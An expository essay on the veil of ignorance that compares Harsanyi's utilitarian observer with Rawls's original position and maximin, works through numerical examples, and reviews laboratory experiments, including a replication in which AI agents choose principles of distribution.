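# The original position and the veil of ignorance, from Harsanyi and Rawls to AI value aggregation

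## Two ways of choosing without knowing who you are: Harsanyi and Rawls

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment about fairness in which people choose the rules of a society, or judge between societies, without knowing which member they will be. John Harsanyi and John Rawls gave the idea its modern forms. Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, used it in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best arrangement produces the most well-being. Rawls, an American philosopher, used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue against utilitarianism.

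A small version of the idea applies when three friends rent a flat with one large, sunny room and two small, dark ones. If they pick rooms before discussing the rent, whoever has the large room will find reasons for an equal split, and the other two will find reasons against it. If they agree on the rent for each room and then draw lots, nobody can set the rents in their own favour, because nobody knows which room they will be paying for. Each of them has to consider the deal from all three rooms, even if they are as selfish as before.

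The idea has precedents. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), judged conduct by whether an impartial spectator, a person with no stake in the matter, could approve of it. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer, fully informed and free of bias, would react. The economist William Vickrey had come closer to the later device in 1945, when he imagined someone choosing which economy to join with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it" (quoted in Mongin 2001, *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*). Unlike Smith's spectator, this person has a stake in the outcome and is impartial only because he does not know whose position he will occupy. Harsanyi, who did not know of Vickrey's paper, also used ignorance instead of detachment to make the chooser impartial, and Rawls's design depends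 on the same move.

### Expected utility

Harsanyi's argument uses the theory of rational choice under risk. A risky option, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a numerical scale from a person's preferences among lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the method with a person who likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. A banana is assigned a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. They take the gamble when p is close to 1 and the strawberry when p is close to 0. The utility of a strawberry is the value of p at which they are indifferent between the two.

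Suppose it is 0.6, and the same test gives 0.2 for an apple. The person likes each fruit as much as its matching banana gamble, so in a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple, we can replace each fruit with its gamble. The toss then gives a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is the toss's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

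The method works for anyone whose preferences meet four axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two lotteries never changes which one they prefer. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed by something else. A person whose preferences meet these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility.

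The zero and unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. If U is a correct scale for a person, so is aU + b for any positive a and any b. We can therefore say that one gap in utility is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another. The procedure for constructing these scales also doesn't link one person's scale to anyone else's.

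### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first stated the argument, without symbols, in two pages of *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He did not formalize the argument, which has four premises, until 1977.

The first concerns what a moral judgement is. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, ask us to imagine a poor man who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether he is being fair or looking after himself. But if he did not know his own income, or anything else about himself that might sway him, we would have no reason to suspect him of self-interest. For Harsanyi, a moral preference is the preference a person would have without that knowledge.

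The second premise is that, in a society of n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them. The third is that the observer also does not know which tastes they will have. In a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi required the observer to imagine having each person's attitudes as well as their circumstances. An observer who hates opera must therefore value an opera lover's season ticket as the opera lover does. In his later work this became the "principle of acceptance", under which an observer who is sure of being a particular person has preferences that match that person's. The fourth premise is that the observer is rational under risk, which for Harsanyi means maximising expected utility.

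The conclusion follows at once. Each society is a lottery over lives, with odds of 1/n, and the observer ranks societies by

W = (1/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ), or (1/n)Σuᵢ for short.

Suppose a society of three people could be arranged in two ways, the first giving them utilities of 9, 5 and 4, and the second 6, 6 and 5. The observer's expected utility is 6 under the first arrangement and about 5.67 under the second, so the observer chooses the first, although its worst-off member has less than the worst-off member of the second.

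The formula gives an average because the observer is certain to be somebody. If the number of people is fixed, the society with the highest average utility also has the highest total, but if populations differ, it may not. Compare a thousand people at utility 10 with three thousand at utility 5. The larger society has the greater total, 15,000 against 10,000, but an observer who is sure to live in whichever society they pick expects 10 in the smaller one and 5 in the larger. To rank societies by total utility, the observer would have to count the risk of never being born, which Harsanyi's set-up doesn't include.

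Adding up these utilities also assumes that Ann's and Bob's are measured in the same units. Harsanyi thought people compare different people's utilities all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. The man is comparing how much each friend would gain, and ranking arrangements by average utility requires only this kind of comparison. Adding 100 to Bob's utility under every arrangement leaves the ranking unchanged, but doubling his utilities gives his interests twice the weight.

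Harsanyi based the common unit on causal laws. People differ in what they get out of the same resources because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If psychology could state the laws that connect these causes to satisfaction, one function would serve for everybody, and our errors in the meantime would be errors about a matter of fact. Mongin objects that knowing what causes a preference does not settle which life to prefer. Suppose a rich banker with expensive tastes and a lighthearted, poor shoemaker both know all the psychology there is. The banker may still prefer the shoemaker's life, tastes included, and the shoemaker may prefer the banker's. Unless we also assume that all observers rank such person-and-situation pairs alike, each observer arrives at his or her own average, and the argument no longer gives one ranking for everyone. This problem seems to me more serious than the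 missing psychology, because no amount of research would solve it.

### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 paper also contains a second argument, which involves no veil at all. Nobody imagines being anybody else. Suppose that each individual's preferences among lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that society's ranking of the same lotteries satisfies them too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent (a condition called Pareto indifference). Harsanyi proved that social utility must then have the form

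W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b, or Σaᵢ Uᵢ + b.

The weights aᵢ may be positive, negative or zero. To make them all positive, we also assume that society prefers one lottery to another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show why such weak assumptions make society's utility a sum of individual utilities. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite fruit or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Both lotteries give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so society must be too, and the lotteries must have the same expected utility for society. If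 society's utility for "both get coconuts" is set at zero, then half the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" equals half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Doubling both sides shows that the value of satisfying both people is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone.

The theorem requires people to share the same probabilities. Suppose two football fans, equally averse to risk, want to bet $100 against each other on a match because each is confident of winning. Whatever happens, one will gain $100 and the other will lose it, and the loss will hurt more than the gain pleases. An observer who weighs the fans equally will therefore prefer that they not bet, whatever single estimate of the odds the observer uses. Society's expected-utility reasoning then conflicts with respect for the fans' unanimous preference.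 Mongin and Pivato set out the general result: if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, no social ranking can satisfy all the theorem's conditions together, except in cases where the two never agree about anything. Citizens disagree about the odds of most things that matter politically, so this heavily restricts the theorem's use.

### A coin toss and a cube root

The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise in 1967, that society's own ranking should obey the independence axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob. The axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ann outright. Diamond thought the toss plainly better, since it gives Bob a chance.

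The philosopher John Broome replied that the example describes the outcomes incompletely. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" and "Bob goes without because nobody considered him" are different outcomes, and the second is unfair to Bob. Once we describe the outcomes fully, the person who favours the toss prefers a better outcome and breaks no axiom. I think the reply works, but it has a drawback. Expected-utility theory requires preferences over every mixture of outcomes, including impossible options in which Bob is certain to "go without after a fair toss" although nobody tosses anything. In 2010 Simon Grant and colleagues proposed a different solution, described by Mongin and Pivato, which transforms each person's expected utility before adding. With square roots, handing Ann the kidney scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5, about 1.41. This method favours the toss, but it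 gives up Harsanyi's plain sum of utilities.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the most influential objection. Even if both theorems hold, they say, the result is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure welfare. Someone who prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 has a utility scale on which the first $500 counts for more than the second. The scale is the same whether the second $500 would do that person less good or they merely dislike gambling. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, show that if a person's true welfare is, say, the cube of this utility, Harsanyi's formula ranks societies by a weighted sum of the cube roots of welfare, which no utilitarian recommends. The ranking is unchanged, but a gain in welfare now counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers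 call prioritarianism.

Broome answers that we may have no clear notion of amounts of well-being until we settle on a way of measuring them, and that preferences under risk are a natural way to do it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, makes this a claim about language. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one definite quantity. Similarly, calling one box "twice the size" of another is ambiguous if we don't say whether we mean height or volume. Harsanyi picked one possible scale and asked whether utilitarianism was true on it. On her view, he did not confuse this scale with another quantity, because no other quantity had been settled as the meaning of "well-being".

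If Greaves is right, Harsanyi may call his conclusion utilitarian, but the word means less than Bentham's readers would have expected. The utility numbers already reflect people's caution about risk, so among very cautious people the "highest average utility" can require a fairly equal split of income. Her defence also covers only the scale within one life, and she accepts the separate complaint that the aggregation theorem leaves the weights between people open. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out a link that holds whether or not Greaves is right. Given the theorem and equal treatment of persons, anyone who is neutral about risks to well-being must also be neutral about inequality in it, and anyone averse to one must be averse to the other.

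### Rawls's original position

Rawls's original position, of which the veil is one part, is more elaborate than Harsanyi's setup and has a narrower purpose. Harsanyi's observer can rank any two states of society, whereas Rawls's parties choose principles for what he called the basic structure: the political constitution, the legal system, the economy with its rules of property, and the family.

The parties are hypothetical representatives of citizens, whom Rawls conceives as free and equal. Like a trustee, each party tries to do as well as possible for the citizen it represents and takes no interest in how the others fare, which rules out both envy and generosity. The citizens need not be selfish, since the aims a party protects may include a faith, a family or a cause.

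According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts about economics, psychology and biology, and they know that resources are moderately scarce and people's altruism is limited. They do not know particular facts, including the class, race, sex, talents or religion of the people they represent, what those people think makes life worth living, and their society's history and wealth. They also do not know the odds of any given position, or what share of the population is poor. Rawls does not let them assume that all positions are equally likely just because they have no grounds to think one likelier than another.

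Rawls's parties must choose for a person whose aims they do not know, so he gives them a list of primary goods, which people want more of whatever else they want: basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, the powers that come with offices and positions, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions, above all equal citizenship, that let people feel their aims in life are worth pursuing. In his later writings, Rawls tied the list to two capacities that every citizen has an interest in developing, the capacity to form and revise a plan of life and a sense of justice.

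The parties choose from a list of principles drawn from the history of political philosophy. The list includes versions of utilitarianism, perfectionism (society should promote human excellence), intuitionism (several principles with no fixed order among them), egoism, various mixtures, and Rawls's own proposal. The parties compare the candidates in pairs until one remains that all accept. The choice must be unanimous, and it is final, so the principles will govern their society in perpetuity. The principles will also be public, so the parties cannot pick a doctrine that works only while most citizens are unaware of it. They must also consider whether people who grow up under the principles would come to support them willingly. Rawls argued that the parties would settle on equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst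 off.

Fleurbaey and colleagues repeat a doubt, raised by Brian Barry and others, about whether the parties in the original position really make an agreement. The parties all have the same information and motives, so whatever convinces one convinces all, and a single chooser would be enough. That seems correct as a description of the reasoning. But treating the choice as an agreement still affects what the chooser has to consider, because making a permanent, public promise is different from preferring one society to another.

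### Where the designs part

Both devices keep the chooser from knowing who he is, but Harsanyi's veil is thin. His observer knows everything about everyone, including their desires, except which of them he will be. The difference matters in a segregated society where many people have come to want segregation. Harsanyi's observer, as the 1955 footnote describes him, has to count the satisfaction of those wants, since he may turn out to be someone who has them. Rawls's parties don't know about them. Rawls wanted principles fit to judge the institutions in which people acquire their desires, and he thought that taking those desires as given would bias the judgment toward the existing order. The drawback is that his parties cannot consider how much a particular measure would mean to the people it affects, which Harsanyi's observer knows in full.

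Harsanyi's observer adds up utilities, so he has to compare one person's gains with another's. Rawls's parties look at shares of primary goods, and they only need to compare levels of these goods to find the worst-off group. The groups are representative social positions, whereas Harsanyi's lottery is over individuals.

Harsanyi and Rawls also differ on whether the parties behind the veil may use probabilities. Moehler (2018) argues that this is a moral decision, not a technical one. On his reading, Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal of them protects the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not simply cancel a loss to another. In the society of three, Harsanyi's observer gave each life a one-third chance and got an average of 6 for one arrangement and 5.67 for the other. Without probabilities, the parties have no weights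 for calculating an average. They can still see that the lowest place is worth 4 in one arrangement and 5 in the other, but they need another rule to decide how much that should count.

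## Average utility or the worst off: the dispute over maximin

Rawls's rule was maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In the society of three, that is the arrangement whose lowest value is 5, rather than the one whose lowest value is 4. In *A Theory of Justice*, he used this rule to argue that the parties would choose his two principles of justice over average utilitarianism.

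The first principle gives every citizen the same basic liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom of conscience, thought, expression and association, the right to hold personal property, equal political liberties and the protections of the rule of law. The second principle has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people can develop their abilities and compete for positions whatever class they start from. The difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they leave the least advantaged better off than any other economic system would. If the worst-off group does equally well under two systems, a fuller version of the difference principle compares the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

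Rawls put these demands in strict order, with basic liberties first, then opportunity, then the difference principle. A government may therefore not censor the press to raise wages, even those of the poorest. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought this far too rigid, because a poor country may need to concentrate power in its government, and perhaps curtail some civil liberties, before its economy can grow. He asked what entitles a philosopher to tell such a country that no gain, however large, could justify even a slight curtailment. Rawls had partly allowed for this case, since he gave liberty strict priority only where social conditions let people exercise their liberties effectively.

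### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls thought maximin was a reasonable rule when three conditions hold together, but not in general. First, the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities. Second, the maximin option guarantees a minimum that the chooser can live with, so that gains above it matter little. Third, the other options include outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position meets all three conditions. The veil hides the odds, and the two principles guarantee equal liberties and a decent share of income. Under average utilitarianism, a large enough benefit to the majority could justify taking away a minority's religious freedom, or even enslaving it.

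Rawls also argued from what he called the strains of commitment. The parties' agreement is final, so they should not accept terms they might be unable to keep. In a utilitarian society, people at the bottom may have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others, who already have more, will gain more than those at the bottom lose. Rawls doubted that people could honour such terms willingly. Under the difference principle, the rich also get less than they might have had, but they still have the most. The argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to end up at the bottom, because even if the chance is small, people should not agree to terms they could not live by if they did.

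### Three societies

Suppose the parties must choose between three societies, each with three groups of equal size. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Society | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 25 | 55 |

Someone who wants the highest average income picks A, while someone who follows maximin picks B, because its bottom group has 30. Someone who wants the highest average with a floor of 20 rules out A and picks C over B.

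But Harsanyi's observer maximises average utility, not average income. The observer has a one-third chance of joining each group, and their choice depends on how utility rises with income. If utility equals income, the observer picks A. Suppose instead that utility is the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying incomes, so we can compare the products of the incomes, which are 100,000 for A, 60,000 for B and 120,000 for C. The observer picks C. Finally, suppose the utility of an income y is −1/y³, which rises steeply at low incomes and is almost flat at high ones. Multiplied by a million for readability, the average utilities are about −334 for A, −20.2 for B and −23.5 for C. The observer picks B, as Rawls would.

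These curves imply very different attitudes to risk. Consider a coin toss between an income of $10,000 and one of $100,000 a year. Someone whose utility equals income would give up the toss for a guaranteed income of at least $55,000. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept about $31,600, and someone with utility −1/y³ would accept about $12,600.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls is therefore about curvature, or how quickly extra income loses value. A utilitarian who thinks it loses value very quickly will often recommend the same policies as Rawls, and Harsanyi expected the two theories to agree in most practical cases. But no utility curve of this kind makes maximizing average utility equivalent to maximin. If the bottom group's income in society B fell from $30,000 to $29,900 while everyone else's rose to $1 million, even the very cautious observer whose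 utility function is −1/y³ would accept the change, but maximin would forbid it.

Like Sen and Weymark, Rawls distrusted utility curves drawn from people's choices among lotteries, because he thought attitudes to gambling had no place in a theory of justice. Harsanyi replied that such choices reveal how much people care about things. In his view, a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 does so because he needs a large sum badly and would hardly miss $5. The choice between A, B and C can depend on whether Rawls or Harsanyi is right.

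### Choosing without odds

The calculations above all gave each group a probability of one third, which Rawls's parties are not allowed to do. Suppose they know only the incomes, and utility equals income. Let p be the chance of landing in the bottom group, and split the remaining chance equally between the other two. Society A is then worth 100 − 90p, B is worth 45 − 15p and C is worth 70 − 45p. A is best if p is below 2/3, C is best between 2/3 and 5/6, and B is best only above 5/6, so a party who picks B is acting as if they were very likely to land in the bottom group.

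Harsanyi argued against maximin that people who refuse to use probabilities still behave as if they had some. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets. One pays $100 if a candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be silly, and your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, and Harsanyi saw no reason to believe that. He thought the parties should treat every position as equally likely when they have no evidence either way. He also defended equal odds on moral grounds, because they give everyone's interests the same initial weight.

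The moral reason is the stronger of the two, because ignorance alone does not determine which rule to use. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) gives four rules for choices without known probabilities. One is to assume equal odds, and another is maximin. A third, minimax regret, minimises the largest amount by which a choice could turn out worse than the best alternative. In our example, a person who chose A could miss out on at most 20, by landing in the bottom group. The figure is 40 for C and 60 for B, so this rule favours A. The fourth, Hurwicz's rule, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, and it selects A, B or C depending on the weight. Harsanyi rejected every rule that does without probabilities, but someone who accepts Rawls's ban on odds needs a further reason to prefer maximin to the others.

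Rawls's other two conditions supply part of that reason. If 10 means destitution, they count heavily against A. But if 25 is enough for a decent life, C has no intolerable outcome, and the conditions no longer favor B. They support a guaranteed minimum, which is less than the difference principle requires.

### Two jobs and two patients

Harsanyi's best-known example concerns someone in New York with two job offers. One is for a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is for an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there the next day, and planes occasionally crash. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, so a follower of maximin must stay in New York however safe the flight is. For the same reason, that person could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi attributed these results to maximin's violation of the continuity axiom.

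The example refutes maximin as a rule for everyday life, but Rawls had not proposed it as one. The traveller has good evidence about air safety and would not be satisfied with the guaranteed minimum, a dull, badly paid job. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguished maximin as a rule for individuals choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fairness for dividing goods in a society. He called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the standard of fairness without relying on the rule. A person can therefore think that an economy should favour its poorest members without applying maximin to their own choices.

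Harsanyi also gave examples against the difference principle as a standard of fairness. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that the principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good. In another example, society can either teach higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it or give a severely disabled person training that would bring a trivial improvement. He said the principle again favours the person who would benefit less.

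Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it does not tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi found this reply inept. He argued that the same question arises when a country divides its medical budget between hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people must be involved before one morality gives way to another. He was right that numbers alone cannot make that difference. But Rawls's distinction is better understood as one between kinds of decision. His principle applies to the basic structure of society, and it identifies the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, which do not include health. On that reading, the cancer patient may not be among the least advantaged. The example then no longer counts against the principle, but the principle gives little guidance on whom a health system should treat, even though a health system is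 a large public institution.

They also disagreed about what it means to respect the person who loses out. Rawls thought that sacrificing a person's prospects for a larger total treats that person merely as a means, which Kant had forbidden. Harsanyi replied that you use someone as a means when you use their body or abilities for your own ends, not when you give a scarce resource to somebody who needs it more. He added that if refusing the cancer patient the drug did count as using him, it would be worse to refuse it to the healthier patient so that the cancer patient could live a few more months. Rawls also thought the parties could defend maximin more easily to their descendants. Harsanyi answered that every descendant except the worst off could complain that their ancestors had given the worst position too much weight.

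### The difference principle without maximin

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls conceded a good deal. He divided the argument into two comparisons. In one, the parties choose between his two principles and unrestricted average utility. He still used the maximin conditions here, but he now said that the absence of probabilities played a minor part. He relied mainly on the claim that his principles guaranteed an acceptable minimum and unrestricted utilitarianism might not.

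The other comparison is harder for Rawls. The rival view now includes equal liberties and fair opportunity, guarantees a social minimum, and maximises average utility above it. None of its outcomes is intolerable, so the argument from maximin no longer applies. In the example, this is the choice between C and B. Rawls defended the difference principle on other grounds, and the main one was reciprocity. Starting from equal shares, those who gain more should do so only in ways that also benefit those who gain less. He also argued that citizens could more easily check whether their institutions satisfied the difference principle, since it does not require comparisons of utility. He admitted that these reasons were less decisive than his case against unrestricted utilitarianism.

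The concession leaves the priority of liberty largely intact but weakens the case for the difference principle, because a party could accept everything Rawls says about disaster and still ask only for a good safety net.

### What people choose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the question to students in Canada, the United States and Poland. They offered each group of five students four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. A group that wanted a floor or a limit had to name the amount.

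Students first studied the principles, passed a test on them and, in the basic version, made four practice choices. After each choice they drew a slip that assigned them to one of five income classes, and they received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then had to agree on one principle, by unanimous secret ballot, for another round with higher stakes. If it failed to agree, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random.

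In the basic version, 23 of 34 groups chose a floor constraint. Two chose to limit the gap, one to maximise the average, and one to maximise the floor. The other seven, all in Poland, reached no agreement after the experimenters mistakenly cut off discussion at five minutes. Across all the versions, 81 groups reached a decision: 63 chose a floor constraint, ten chose to maximise the average, seven to limit the gap, and still only one to maximise the floor.

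Some of the variations should have made groups more likely to choose Rawls's principle. In one, the experimenters credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it, expecting the threat of loss to draw attention to the worst outcome. In another, they raised the stakes by using practice distributions with lower floors and higher ceilings. Of the 30 groups that faced losses, higher stakes or both, none chose to maximise the floor.

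The veil in these experiments was somewhere between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Frohlich and Oppenheimer showed students one example with the share of the population in each class, including 5% at the top and 10% at the bottom, then told them that the shares would vary from case to case and gave only the average incomes. In the group round, students did not even know which distributions were available. They knew they would be assigned to a class by chance, but not the odds of each class. Unlike Rawls's parties, they also knew their own tastes, politics and background, although these were poor predictors of which principles they preferred.

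However, "floor constraint" covers a wide range of views, and depending on where the floor is set, it can lead to the same choice as either side of the dispute. In the training example, the four distributions had lowest incomes of $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $15,000, and the one with the $12,000 floor had the highest average. North American groups that chose a floor set it at about $11,000 on average. That floor would exclude none of the four distributions, so these groups would end up with the highest average, like Harsanyi. Polish groups set an average floor of nearly $20,000, which none of the distributions could meet. Under the experiment's rules for the group round, a group that set an unattainable floor got the distribution with the highest floor available, which is the one maximin recommends.

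The result is poor evidence about what Rawls's parties would choose, because the laboratory stakes were only small payments, with no intolerable outcome and no basic liberties at risk. It does show that most groups are attracted to the compromise that Rawls found hardest to answer. Students wanted nobody to go hungry, but they also wanted to reward work and keep their own chance of a high income.

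Rawls gets more support when individuals are asked to rate distributions. In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked people to advise an imaginary society they did not belong to. Participants scored nine income distributions from 0 to 10. The distributions varied in inequality and had average incomes from $32,000 to $55,000. A considerable minority scored them in line with maximin. As outsiders, the participants were closer to Smith's spectator than to anyone behind a veil, and they did not have to persuade a group. Many also weighed several considerations at once, including equality, need, merit and total income, which a choice between four ready-made principles can hide.

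Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied the veil to specific moral dilemmas in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), using seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total. Two of the dilemmas were whether to push a man off a footbridge to his death to stop a trolley from killing five others, and whether to take oxygen from one hospital patient so that surgeons could save nine earthquake victims. The others were whether a self-driving car should risk its passenger or a larger number of pedestrians, and whether to donate real money to a more or a less effective charity. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected. When they then answered the ordinary version of the dilemma, they favoured the greater good more often than people who had not done the exercise.

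This is Harsanyi's veil, with the odds stated. Behind it, pushing the man raises your chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so people's answer is not surprising. More interestingly, the exercise still influenced people after the veil was removed. But the life-and-death cases cannot decide between Harsanyi and Rawls. Somebody dies whatever you do, so the options tie under plain maximin. The fuller version breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, and it also favours saving the larger number. When helping the worst off conflicts with maximising the total, the veil can lead people to favour the worst off, as Laura Weidinger and colleagues found when they asked people to choose principles for an AI assistant.

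Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's basic experiment with AI agents in place of students. They told the agents to act like college students and had them take turns speaking and vote by secret ballot. For the main comparison they used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They then tried other models, three from Chinese developers and three from American ones, and separately varied the language of the Gemini agents.

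| Groups | Floor constraint | Maximum floor | Maximum average | Limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini agents (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini, Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

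The Gemini agents favoured the floor constraint even more than the students did. But with the Chinese models, almost as many groups chose to maximise the floor as chose a floor constraint. Only one human group had chosen to maximise the floor in any version of the original experiment. Agents working in Spanish rarely switched to another principle, but nearly half of their groups failed to agree.

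These groups should not be counted as further support for the floor constraint, because the agents had only an imaginary bank balance at stake and may have picked up the answer from texts about Rawls or the original experiment. Deck and colleagues also warn against treating agents as substitutes for human subjects. Their results are more useful as evidence about the models. Behind the same veil and with the same four principles, support for maximin varied from almost none to 14 groups in 33, depending on the model.

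## Whether a choice behind the veil can justify anything

Even if philosophers proved that people behind the veil would choose the difference principle, a well-paid surgeon could still ask why she should pay higher taxes because of a choice she never made, in a situation nobody has ever been in.

### Why a hypothetical agreement should matter

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), argued that the imagined agreement gives no reason to hold people to its terms, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An actual contract does give such a reason, even if people misjudged their interests when they signed it.

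He imagines two poker players who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first can say, "You would have agreed to this if I had brought it up before we started." The remark points out that abandoning the hand is fair, and it would carry no weight otherwise. In another example, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. After he learns its worth on Tuesday, a court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

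Dworkin argues that the principle is in everyone's interest only in the sense in which a bet at good odds is in a gambler's interest before the race. The surgeon is like a gambler who already knows the result, so this may give her no reason to accept the principle. A defender of Rawls might say that she is relying on knowledge she ought to ignore, such as her talent and income. Dworkin replies that if principles favouring the talented are obviously unfair, we can reject them without imagining a veil. If they are not obviously unfair, the veil does more than screen out unfair proposals. It also makes people cautious by depriving them of information, and the surgeon needs a reason to be bound by that caution.

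Rawls said that the conditions of the original position are ones we already accept, or would accept after reflection. He did not claim that the agreement creates an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the device as a way "to help us work out what we now think". Most people agree, for example, that a person's race is no reason to give them fewer rights, and Rawls represents this conviction by keeping the parties ignorant of their race. He does the same with other convictions about fairness and asks what follows from all of them together. On this reading, he tells the surgeon that her own beliefs about fair reasons lead to the difference principle. She can answer by rejecting one of those beliefs or by finding a mistake in the argument.

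This reply concedes most of Dworkin's point, and Dworkin himself later treated the original position as a halfway stage in a deeper theory, which he thought rested on a right to equal concern and respect. But if the convictions justify the principles, it is unclear why we need the imagined choice. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would drop it and ask directly which principles nobody could reasonably reject, because he thinks self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* defends the agreement by comparing it to the rules of inference in a proof, which add no premises but are needed to reach the conclusion. Véronique Munoz-Dardé, writing in Revista IDEES, gives a more practical defence. We live in unjust societies, and some of their injustices seem natural to us, so it helps to have a method that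 makes us look at institutions from outside our own place in them. Her defence is better, because rules of inference determine what follows from premises, whereas Rawls came to admit that the parties must weigh many considerations by judgment.

Dworkin's objection has less force against Harsanyi, whose observer only forms a moral preference, so nobody agrees to anything. The surgeon may ask why she should act on her moral preferences, but that question arises for every moral theory. The painting example is still awkward for Harsanyi, because a person who does badly in the society with the highest average utility never chose to take that gamble and may not care that the odds were good.

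### Real uncertainty and evolved fairness

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for an agreement that real people could make. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagined citizens deciding how large a majority a law should need. Each citizen knows who she is, but the rule will govern many votes over many years, and she can't predict how often she will lose. If a small group can pass laws, others will often pass laws that harm her. If everyone must agree, each decision will take a lot of time and effort to negotiate. She therefore wants the majority that minimizes the combined expected burden of harmful laws and bargaining. Since the others are also uncertain, they may all agree on a rule that later lets some of them outvote the rest.

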